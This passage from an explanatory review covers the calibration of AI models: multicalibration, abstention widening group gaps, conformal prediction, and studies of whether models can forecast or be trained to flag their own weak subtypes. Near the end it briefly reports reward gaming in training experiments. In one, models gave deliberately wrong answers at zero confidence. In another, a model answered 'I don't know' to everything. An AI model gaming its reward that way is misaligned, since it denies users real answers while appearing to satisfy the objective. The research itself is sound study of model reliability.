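Suppose the list for the 1,000 invented answers contains two groups, "rare" and "all". The first correction moves the rare answers from 90% to 45%, which lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.45², or about 0.020. The second correction moves the common answers, the only ones still at 90%, to 95%. Every score now matches the accuracy of its subtype. Discrimination also improves, from an AUC of 0.5 to 0.75. The answers don't change, and the model still gets 55 of the 100 rare cases wrong.

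The guarantee covers only groups that the developer can specify. The developer doesn't have to name each group and can instead include every group that a certain kind of program can pick out, such as all groups defined by a short combination of recorded attributes. But a subtype may stay miscalibrated if no program of that kind can recognise it from the information about a case.

The groups also have to be large enough. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' upper bound, the number of labelled cases needed grows with 1/γ^1.5, where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases, so covering groups a tenth as common could take about 32 times as much data. Adding more groups of the same size requires much less extra data, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the algorithm has to check each group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

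According to Fedorova and colleagues, Detommaso and others applied multicalibration to language models in 2024, grouping questions by topic. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning. To form these groups, a language model answered yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or independently checked a step. The team tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with four sets of questions. The table gives Brier scores on new questions, where lower is better.

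| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting all answers in the same way. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the score by a further 4.5–15.0%. Correcting by reasoning group alone, without topic information, also improved calibration within topics. In all six topics plotted, when the reasoning expressed uncertainty, answers with very high initial confidence were less accurate than predicted.

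This could help with subtypes that nobody has listed, as long as the model reasons differently about them. It would probably do little for a model that accepts an impossible premise and calculates an answer without any sign of doubt. The method also needs known answers for cases like those the system will meet. In tests, each correction worked best on the question set it came from, though corrections that used the reasoning groups transferred well to a different set.

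Groups are easier to specify by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examines calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages. Researchers usually take confidence scores from a network's last layer, which the paper suggests reflects the dominance of English in training. One of its methods chooses layers separately for each language. But labelling the groups may not be enough to fix calibration. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier research in which examples from several languages only partly corrected the poorer calibration outside English.

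### How abstention can widen a gap

A system that abstains when its confidence is low usually becomes more accurate on the cases it still answers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether this holds within each group, using five datasets on which classifiers were known to rely on a misleading cue. In one, the classifier looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays and could use chest tubes and other devices as a shortcut, much like the pneumothorax detector.

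Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but accuracy on the group where it was lowest often didn't. It fell on that group when the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, where the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

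Abstention lowers a model's accuracy on a group of cases when it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 rare cases right, 20 of them with low confidence, and 50 wrong, only 5 of them with low confidence. If it abstains on all the low-confidence cases, 30 right answers and 45 wrong ones remain, so its accuracy on the cases it answers falls from 50% to 40%.

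| Subtype (invented figures) | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Right after abstaining | Wrong after abstaining | Accuracy after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 855 | 45 | 95% | 770 | 15 | 98% |
| Rare | 50 | 50 | 50% | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| All | 905 | 95 | 90.5% | 800 | 60 | 93% |

Abstention reduces the number of wrong answers on rare cases from 50 to 45, so there are fewer silent failures. But each remaining answer is less likely to be right, and a user who knows that the system abstains when unsure may trust it more. A developer who saw only the bottom row would miss the lower accuracy on rare cases and conclude that abstention was working.

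To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each answer a *margin*, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins closest to zero. They proved that for a group whose margins follow a symmetrical curve of a common type, such as a bell curve, abstaining more never lowers accuracy that starts above 50% and never raises accuracy that starts below 50%. The theorem doesn't cover the invented rare subtype, whose margins are lopsided because most of its wrong answers are confident.

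Even when abstention helps every group, it can help the weak ones less. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. In the invented example, the imaginary classifier would be about 58% accurate on the rare subtype, compared with 40% for the original. The real classifiers also did substantially worse on their worst groups than their imaginary counterparts.

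Meeting the standard is difficult when the groups' error rates are far apart to begin with. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of cases outside a weak subtype and 40% of cases within it, the share of cases at the very lowest confidence must be at least eight times as large within the subtype as outside it. A classifier that relies on a misleading cue is unlikely to show this pattern, because the cue makes it confident when it is wrong.

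Reducing the differences between groups before adding abstention worked better. The researchers trained new classifiers to do as well as possible on whichever group currently had the worst results. As these classifiers abstained more, accuracy on the worst group consistently improved, although small gaps from the even standard remained on two datasets, including the X-rays. This training requires group labels, so it can't help with a subtype that nobody has identified. The datasets were also chosen for their misleading cues, so the results show that abstention can widen gaps, but not how often it does.

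### Why no method can guarantee every case

*Conformal prediction* gives a range of answers instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the range contains the truth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor telling a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure.

In the simplest version, a developer trains a model on one part of the data, then measures its errors on another part. If the second part has 99 patients, the developer sorts the model's 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest. Adding and subtracting that amount from each new prediction gives a range that contains the true value at least 95% of the time on average. This works for any model and any pattern in the data, as long as the new patients come from the same population as the old ones.

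The guarantee holds only on average across patients. As Barber and colleagues point out, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else. If 4% of patients were under 25 and the ranges were right for 99% of the others, the overall rate would still be 95%.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each patient's exact combination of age, symptoms and other measurements. Earlier researchers had proved this impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the ranges are infinitely wide on average for almost every patient. When measurements vary continuously, the data may contain no other patient with exactly the same values, so they can't rule out a sudden change in outcomes at those values. The result doesn't apply to values that recur, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest drain, because a developer can collect many cases with each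 value.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could at least protect every group above a certain size, without knowing in advance which groups mattered. A crude approach is to demand a higher overall rate. To guarantee 95% for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, a developer can demand 99.5% overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. For groups of 1%, the overall rate has to be 99.95%. The simple method then needs at least 1,999 patients in the second part of the data to give a finite range, and the ranges may be too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude approach.

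A developer can get more useful guarantees by limiting the groups in advance, for example to patients who are similar by some chosen measure. Barber and colleagues adapted the simple method to do this. As with multicalibration, somebody has to decide which groups to protect. Researchers are still looking for guarantees that are stronger than an average but weaker than a guarantee for each individual, according to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), but the limits remain.

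### When to flag an answer

A system without a guarantee for each case can still flag the cases that are worth checking. A flag is worthwhile when

chance of error × loss avoided > cost of a check

The loss avoided is the harm the error would do, multiplied by the chance that the check catches it. Jones and colleagues trace the idea of abstaining when uncertain to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

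In the earlier example of 1,000 answers given at 90% confidence, 5% of the common ones and 55% of the rare ones are wrong. If a check costs $1, always catches an error, and saves $4 when it does, checking an answer is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong is above 25%. A developer who knew only the average error rate, 10%, would flag no answers for checking.

| Policy (invented figures) | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
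|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flag the rare subtype | 100 | 180 | 280 |

Checking a rare case saves 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 on average, more than twice the cost of the check. Using the average error rate to decide whether to check leads to the wrong decision for all 100 of these cases.

Relying on the average error rate can also lead to too many checks. If catching an error saved 15 instead of 4, checking every case would seem worthwhile, since the average saving per check would be 0.10 × 15 = 1.5. Checking everything would cost 1,000. Flagging only the rare subtype would cost 775 in total, because a check on a common case would still save only 0.75.

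The model's confidence in the rule would not help here, because 90% confidence implies the same 10% chance of error for every answer. The result may be worse in practice, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that current language models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average.

Sometimes the rule favours checking the more confident answers. In the abstention example, 20% of the low-confidence answers on rare cases were wrong (5 of 25), compared with 60% of the more confident ones (45 of 75). With a threshold of 25%, only the more confident answers need checking.

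The loss from an error can also differ between subtypes. If missing an untreated pneumothorax were 50 times as bad as having to do a check, a check that always caught the error would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a miss was above 2%. If the doctor reading the flagged X-ray would overlook half of the cases the model missed, the threshold would rise to 4%, and if the doctor ignored the flag, it would prevent no loss.

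## Experiments in which models predict their own weak subtypes

To decide which answers to flag for checking, a developer needs to know how often a model fails on each subtype. If the model could predict these failure rates itself, users could get a warning before anyone had labelled and scored test cases.

Predicting accuracy on a subtype is a different ability from assigning confidence to a single answer. A model could correctly predict that it will get 40% of rare cases right without being able to identify which ones. It is also possible for a model to assign lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, yet predict the same score for every subtype. Evidence about one ability is therefore weak evidence about the other.

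### Forecasts for kinds of visual question

Kim and Moon asked GLM-4.6V-Flash for the forecasts described earlier, and they put the same forecasting questions to 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used 12,855 questions from 19 existing benchmarks and sorted them into 13 kinds, such as counting objects, reading text and solving maths problems from a diagram. These kinds are broader than a subtype such as pneumothorax without a chest drain, but they all belong to one task, answering questions about images.

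Each model made its forecasts before it answered the evaluation questions. The researchers asked for the forecasts in three wordings and averaged the replies. Most results cover 26 open models and 11 subtypes. They exclude two subtypes whose questions did not rank the models reliably, and one open model that often ignored the answer format.

Of the 26 open models, 23 forecast higher scores than they achieved. On average they forecast 84% and scored 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models forecast too low, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra forecast 86% overall and scored 87%, but its lowest forecast was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

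To test whether models know which kinds are harder for them, Kim and Moon compared seven of the kinds in pairs. A model got a pair right if it forecast lower accuracy for the kind on which it did worse, and pairs with bigger gaps in accuracy counted for more. The open models' forecasts were right for 52% of pairs, barely better than chance. Ranking the kinds by the other open models' average accuracy gave the correct order for 94%, and no open model's own forecasts did as well. More accurate models were no better than weaker ones at forecasting which kind would be harder for them.

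When asked directly which of two kinds it would do better on, a model chose correctly only 42% of the time. In 67% of its replies, it named whichever kind the prompt listed first, so ability had little to do with many of these choices.

The figure of 52% depends somewhat on the prompt. It rose to between 58% and 68% with other example questions, and was 62% when one prompt described all 13 kinds. Models also did slightly better when asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead of themselves, picking the kind that was harder for them in 59% of pairs. The models apparently contain some information about what is generally difficult but don't fully use it when asked about themselves.

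Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model to beat the other models' average, scoring 85% against their 70%. When asked to choose directly between two kinds, it was right 49% of the time.

### Separating a model's own weaknesses from shared difficulty

The other models' average is such a good guide because the same kinds of question tend to be hard for all the models. Kim and Moon attributed 44% of the variation in the open models' scores to the difficulty of the kind of question, 36% to the model's overall ability, and 20% to each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Chance explains little of that last part, which had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, because the limited number of questions would produce only about 1.6.

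As a stricter standard than the other models' average, Kim and Moon used a *partial correlation*, which removes the shared difficulty before comparing forecasts with results. For each model, they fitted two straight lines across the 11 kinds:

accuracy = a + b × other models' average + e

forecast = c + d × other models' average + f

The remainder e is positive where the model does better than the other models' results suggest, and f is positive where its forecast is higher than those results suggest. The score is the correlation between e and f. It is zero if the model gives the same forecast for everything or if its forecasts reflect only the difficulty shared across models.

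For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the calculation gives these figures, with accuracy and forecasts in percent and remainders in percentage points:

| Kind of question | Forecast | Accuracy | Other models' average | Accuracy remainder (e) | Forecast remainder (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in large images | 82 | 76 | 66 | +8 | −4 |
| Reading text | 98 | 81 | 72 | +6 | +13 |
| Counting | 87 | 77 | 71 | +3 | +1 |
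| 3D distance | 80 | 87 | 80 | +2 | −4 |
| Relative depth | 82 | 89 | 84 | 0 | −1 |
| Reasoning about charts | 85 | 76 | 73 | −1 | 0 |
| Expert-level questions | 88 | 57 | 58 | −2 | +1 |
| Reading values from charts | 88 | 69 | 69 | −3 | +3 |
| Recognising attributes | 83 | 76 | 76 | −4 | −1 |
| Spatial relations | 80 | 88 | 86 | −4 | −3 |
| Visual maths | 82 | 52 | 57 | −5 | −6 |

The model was unusually good at reading text and unusually bad at visual maths, and its forecasts moved in the right direction for both. Its greatest relative strength was small details, but its forecast there was below the line. The correlation between the two remainders is +0.33, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because nearly all of it comes from reading text. Leaving out that row and refitting the lines to these rounded figures gives a correlation of about zero.

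With only 11 kinds, one lucky forecast can change a model's score a lot, so the average over many models is more informative. The 26 open models averaged +0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to +0.28). Even a positive average could come from beliefs that all the models share, such as that reading text is easy. To check this, Kim and Moon replaced each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves, which scored −0.01. The models' own forecasts scored 0.13 higher, but the confidence interval for that difference just included zero. With four other sets of example questions, the models' average was only 0.02 to 0.05. At best, the forecasts contain a little information about each model's own weaknesses.

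### Degraded images and crowded scenes

Kim and Moon also asked models to forecast their accuracy as the images changed but the kind of question stayed the same, which is closer to a hidden competence boundary. For four kinds of question, they lowered the image resolution in steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and separately added blur, noise, heavy JPEG compression, or grey rectangles covering part of the picture. For counting, they used photographs with increasing numbers of objects, from 1–3 up to 21–50. They compared each model's forecast drop in accuracy with its actual drop and with the average drop of the other open models.

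| Change | Open models tested | Forecast nearly the same accuracy throughout | Forecast too large a drop | Less accurate than the other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | 27 | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| More objects | 27 | 22 | 0 | 23 |
| Blur | 25 | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 8 | 9 | 24 |
| Hidden areas | 25 | 1 | 18 | 25 |
| Noise | 25 | 1 | 13 | 25 |

The models overestimated their accuracy in some conditions and underestimated it in others. Every open model underestimated how much harder counting becomes with more objects, and most expected to count 21–50 objects about as well as 1–3. A user who relied on those forecasts would get no warning that the larger counts were less reliable. Many models expected their accuracy to fall to zero on blurred images, but it fell only to the level of guessing, which still gets some multiple-choice questions right.

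Some proprietary models did much better. Under blur, compression, hidden areas and noise, the forecasts of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further from the truth than the other models' average, compared with 15 points for the typical open model. At lower resolution, both models' forecasts were slightly more accurate than that average. On counting, Claude Sonnet 5.5's forecasts were clearly more accurate than the average, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were about as accurate. These results are less impressive than they seem, because the average comes from open models with lower accuracy. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost far less accuracy than the open models as the number of objects grew, so the open models' average predicted their accuracy poorly.

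### What models learn from their past results

Models might forecast better if they could see their past results. Kim and Moon gave each open model up to 15 questions of the same kind that it had already answered, with each answer marked right or wrong. The average forecast error fell from 22 percentage points to 12. With the same answers unmarked, it fell only to 19, so the models could hardly judge from the answers alone how well they had done.

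Repeating the score in the record would have given an error of about 9 points. Miscounting the marks doesn't explain the difference, because the error was still about 12 points when the researchers replaced the record with a line stating the number of correct answers. Most of the forecasts that differed from the stated score were above it. When the researchers presented another model's record as the model's own, forecasts moved towards it by about 5 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records. The record therefore works as ordinary evidence, whichever model it comes from, and someone has to mark the answers to produce it.

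A record covers only the kinds of question the model has already tried. To see whether models could learn to predict their results on new kinds, Kim and Moon trained three open models to predict their own accuracy. They divided the questions into 31 narrower kinds and 109 combinations of image quality or object count, and tested each model only on kinds it had not trained on. They also trained a copy of each model on the results of a different model with similar overall accuracy but different strengths. If a model learns something about itself, training on its own results should work better than training on the other model's.

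The table gives results for the new kinds of question. The last two columns use the pair test with direct choices and the partial correlation.

| Model | Results used in training | Forecast minus accuracy (points) | Correct choices between two kinds | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | +15.6 | 48% | +0.08 |
| | Its own | +2.3 | 53% | −0.49 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −7.5 | 61% | −0.31 |
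| Gemma-4-31B | None | +12.8 | 57% | +0.12 |
| | Its own | −0.9 | 48% | −0.11 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash | −9.1 | 63% | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | +14.8 | 50% | −0.01 |
| | Its own | +0.2 | 68% | +0.36 |
| | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | +7.6 | 52% | +0.40 |

Training models on their own results almost eliminated their general overconfidence, even on new kinds of question. Training them on another model's results instead moved their forecasts towards that model's level. But the models did not learn which kinds of question were hard for them. When they chose which of two kinds was harder for them, they were right 48–68% of the time, compared with 94–96% for the other models' average.

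The apparent exception is GLM-4.6V-Flash, whose partial correlation rose from about zero to +0.36 after training on its own results. It rose to +0.40 after training on results from Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which tends to be strong where GLM is weak, so GLM's own results can't explain the improvement. The evidence is limited to three models and about two dozen kinds of question per training run, and other training methods may do better.

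### Deciding what to hand over

A model can use inexact forecasts to decide which questions to pass to a stronger system, as long as the forecasts put the kinds of question in roughly the right order. Kim and Moon simulated these hand-overs with 550 questions, 50 of each kind. They handed over the kind with the lowest forecast first, then the next lowest, and counted every handed-over question as correct. They averaged the overall accuracy over every possible number of hand-overs, then scaled the average so that a random order scored 0 and the best order scored 1.

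The open models' forecasts scored 0.02 on average, so following them was hardly better than choosing at random which kinds to hand over. Individual scores ranged from −0.81 to 0.94. Using the other models' average accuracy as the forecast scored 0.84. For the three trained models, the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.59 after training on their own results and to 0.49 after training on another model's.

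The second decision was how small an image a model could use to save money without losing more accuracy than the user would accept. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 levels of image quality away from the best one, twice as far as choices based on the other models' average. Training the three models to predict their drops in accuracy reduced this distance from 1.7 levels to 1.0, but choices based on the other models' average were only 0.7 levels away. For both decisions, a developer who has published results for other models would usually do better to use those than to ask the model.

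### The signal in answer probabilities

Kim and Moon then looked at the answer probability on five questions of each kind. For a reply made of k words or pieces of words, they combined the probabilities of the pieces into a geometric mean:

answer probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)^(1/k)

A reply with two pieces whose probabilities were 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6. The researchers averaged these scores over the five questions, without needing to know the correct answers.

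| Partial correlation with accuracy | Forecast before answering | Answer probability, 5 questions per kind | Answer probability, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models (average) | +0.12 | +0.26 | +0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.45 | +0.16 | +0.49 |

With five questions per kind, the correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions gave a correlation of −0.01, so the signal doesn't come from a feature of the questions that any model would detect. The signal also tracked each model's own loss of accuracy as the resolution fell.

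Answer probabilities probably reveal more partly because the model has to process the actual images to produce them. A forecast is based on a description and two examples, and may reflect what the model learned in training about which tasks people call hard. Kim and Moon also checked whether the internal activations of the three models they trained, recorded before each model answered, contained information about that model's particular weaknesses. They could read anything they found equally well from another model's activations, though they had little data for this test.

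Timing isn't the whole explanation, because the models could not state the information even after answering. When the researchers asked for confidence right after each answer, the partial correlation was only +0.13. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. Its estimates improved somewhat for degraded images, but another model that read the same answers did about as well, and neither model's estimates improved for different kinds of question.

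The signal is weak in practical terms. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, and these strengths and weaknesses are a small part of what makes a kind of question hard. Using answer probabilities to decide what to hand over scored 0.11 with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all the questions, compared with 0.84 for the other models' average. The probabilities were available for only two of the six proprietary models.

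Nearly all of these results come from models with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Kim and Moon repeated the tests on two models with reasoning on. The forecasts became less overconfident, and for Qwen3.8-27B the average error across image conditions fell from 32 points to 9. In the pair test, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 21% correct to 56%, and Gemma-4-31B from 64% to 78%. The other models' average was right for 51% and 89% of the same pairs, respectively. Reasoning may improve forecasts, but two models are too few to show by how much.

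### Forecasts for academic subjects

Text-only language models show a similar split, with weak models overestimating their accuracy and strong ones underestimating it. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in 20 subjects from the MMLU test. On average, Qwen2.5-7B's estimates were 25 points too high, Claude Opus 4.7's were 23 points too low, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's were 68 points too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% of questions correctly, so its estimates must have averaged about 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

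The study is much less informative about weak subjects. The researchers compared the estimates with scores from sessions of 50 questions, or an average of 2.5 questions per subject. If a model got 90% right in every subject and estimated 90% for each, its estimates would still differ from its scores on three questions by about 15 points on average, through chance alone. GPT-5.5's average error was 14 points. A test this noisy can detect a general bias but can hardly show whether a model can identify its weak subjects.

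Yin and colleagues also let the models reread each session, including comments from simulated users who sometimes gave wrong feedback or none. For 15 of the 18 models, the new estimates were worse than the ones they had made without any history. When the researchers supplied the true scores for each subject, every model repeated them exactly. In a separate test with correct marks on every answer, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within about one point, while Qwen2.5-7B was off by 16.5 points. Strong models can evidently tally their results from a reliable record, but users' comments may not provide one.

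### Forecasts for single coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models one problem at a time from a set of 1,140 Python programming problems and asked them to estimate their chance of solving it, without attempting it. As in Kim and Moon's study, the forecasts came before any answer, but each concerned a single problem instead of a subtype.

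All the models were overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve, but their predictions were still unreliable. Newer and larger models from Meta and OpenAI were no better at this than older ones. Claude models improved from one generation to the next, but most still had a lower AUC than several competing models.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a faulty one. The model could decline any contract and see the results of its earlier ones. It could solve half of the problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

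Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as its failures mounted, settled at about half by the fifth, and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet profited because it became more cautious, not because it got better at telling easy problems from hard ones. As an invented example, suppose a model is offered 100 such contracts and can solve 50 of the problems, 35 of which are in the half it feels more confident about. If it accepts everything, it breaks even. If it accepts only the more confident half, it solves 35, fails 15 and earns $20. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions mostly fitted their stated chances of success, and that they chose badly because those estimates were too high.

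The contracts used only problems that either all the tested models had solved or all had failed, apart from small adjustments for two models added later. A model could therefore choose well by recognising what is hard for language models in general, so the experiment can't show whether models know their own particular weaknesses. It does show whether they act sensibly on a forecast.

The third experiment tested ten models on 499 longer tasks that required fixing a fault in an existing program. After each action, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to complete, which made it more informative. Later it also rose gradually on the tasks they were failing, which made it much less informative. Only GPT-4o became substantially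 less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, including the newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its own ability in Kim and Moon's tests, so overconfidence may no longer be universal, but those tests used visual questions, which are very different from programming.

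People are not obviously better at this. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash et al., 2025) compared people with several language models on factual questions whose answers they could not look up. People were overconfident both before and after answering, and so was every model except Claude Sonnet, which was underconfident beforehand. Neither people nor models were much better than chance at judging which of their answers were right.

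### Confidence in single answers, by subject

Other researchers have asked models to state their confidence after each answer and then compared the results across subjects. This shows where a model's warnings are least reliable, but not whether the model could have named its weak subjects.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties. In a second prompt, they asked each model how certain it was of its answer. The average calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. The models were also most accurate on skin and least accurate on social and preventive medicine.

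A model that ignored the specialty when stating its confidence could produce this pattern. If it always stated 95% confidence, its calibration error would be zero in a specialty where it got 95% right and 0.14 in one where it got 81% right. Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty of the questions or test whether the differences could be due to chance. Of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error averaged over specialties (0.060), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127).

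Medical questions can also test whether a model notices when it has no correct answer to give. Griot and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the metacognition (awareness of their own knowledge and its limits) that medical reasoning needs. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) revisits their test, MetaMedQA, with GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5. It treats metacognition as several abilities that may be separate, including being less confident when wrong, noticing that the correct option is missing, and recognising a question whose answer is unknown. A model good at one of these could still fail silently on cases that require another.

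The broadest comparison, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), gave 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions in six groups of subjects and measured how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). The applied questions also had the lowest average accuracy, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. A system that abstains below a fixed confidence level would probably catch a smaller share of its errors in science and logic than in law.

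The profiles of individual models are much less reliable than these averages. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half barely predicted its pattern in the other, with a median correlation of 0.16. The typical model made only about 20 errors in each group, and the AUC depends on comparing those few errors with the right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gap, with an AUC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science. This gap isn't visible in its overall AUC of 0.712. But the model answered only 981 of the questions, and the largest gap among 33 models is probably partly due to luck.

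The first version of Cacioli's paper had also reported that the confidence of one model, GPT-oss-120B, was almost useless, with an AUC of 0.530. But the model had given no readable confidence for 980 questions, and the program collecting the answers had filled in a confidence of 50 for each. Without those values, the AUC was 0.800.

A model's AUC can rise without the model becoming less confident in its mistakes. Cacioli looked at how newer models did on questions their predecessors had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 31B answered 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors correctly, but it was nearly as confident as its predecessor on the ones it still got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors. Its average confidence on the rest fell from 89% to 81%, which gave users slightly more warning, but hardly enough to make them check.

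## Experiments in training models to flag their weak subtypes

Kim and Moon trained three models on the models' own results. The models lost most of their general overconfidence but did not learn which kinds of question were hard for them. Most other training experiments have the narrower aim of teaching a language model to judge one answer at a time. If that worked equally well on every subtype, the model's confidence would drop on its weak ones, and users would get a warning even if nobody had named those subtypes.

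### Why honest confidence earns the best score

In ordinary reasoning training, a model's reward is simply the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right:

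| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.14 |

The honest figure, 40%, has the lowest average penalty. In general, if p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence,

average penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

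The stated confidence q doesn't affect the first part, and the second part is zero only when q equals p. Squaring is essential because if the penalty were just the distance between confidence and outcome, it would average 0.4 + 0.2q in this example, and the model would get the lowest average penalty by always stating 0%.

The reward for right answers matters too, because with the penalty alone a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. When Damani and colleagues tried the penalty alone, accuracy fell to zero. With both parts, an answer whose stated confidence matches its probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

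The rule gives only a weak incentive to learn about rare subtypes. If the invented detector outputs a confidence of 95.1% every time, its average penalty is 0.047. If it learns to output 98% for common cases and 40% for rare ones, the penalty falls to 0.031. Learning where the boundary lies therefore reduces the penalty by at most 0.016, and the reduction would be only about 0.002 if the rare subtype made up 0.5% of cases instead of 5%.

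### Learning from right and wrong answers

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini each question ten times and counted how many replies matched the most common one. They used the answer key to work out how often the most common reply was right at each level of agreement. When eight of the ten replies matched, for example, the most common reply might be right only 35% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples that gave its most common reply and stated that accuracy, with a little random noise added, as its confidence.

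Models trained to state their raw level of agreement, without the answer key, separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as models trained with the key, but their calibration error was 0.27 higher on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They used 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence.

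On new questions of this type, the model was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training, and its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. All these questions included both necessary paragraphs. The model was presumably less accurate when paragraphs were missing, so its confidence seems to have matched its accuracy in this condition, not just on average across all three. This is encouraging, though a missing paragraph is probably easier to notice than most weak subtypes. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same reward but also has the model state confidence in its reasoning.

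Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matched whether it had answered correctly. To train it, they made copies with small random changes, scored each copy on these question pairs, and moved the model towards the copies that scored best. When they gave only the second point, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every trivia question.

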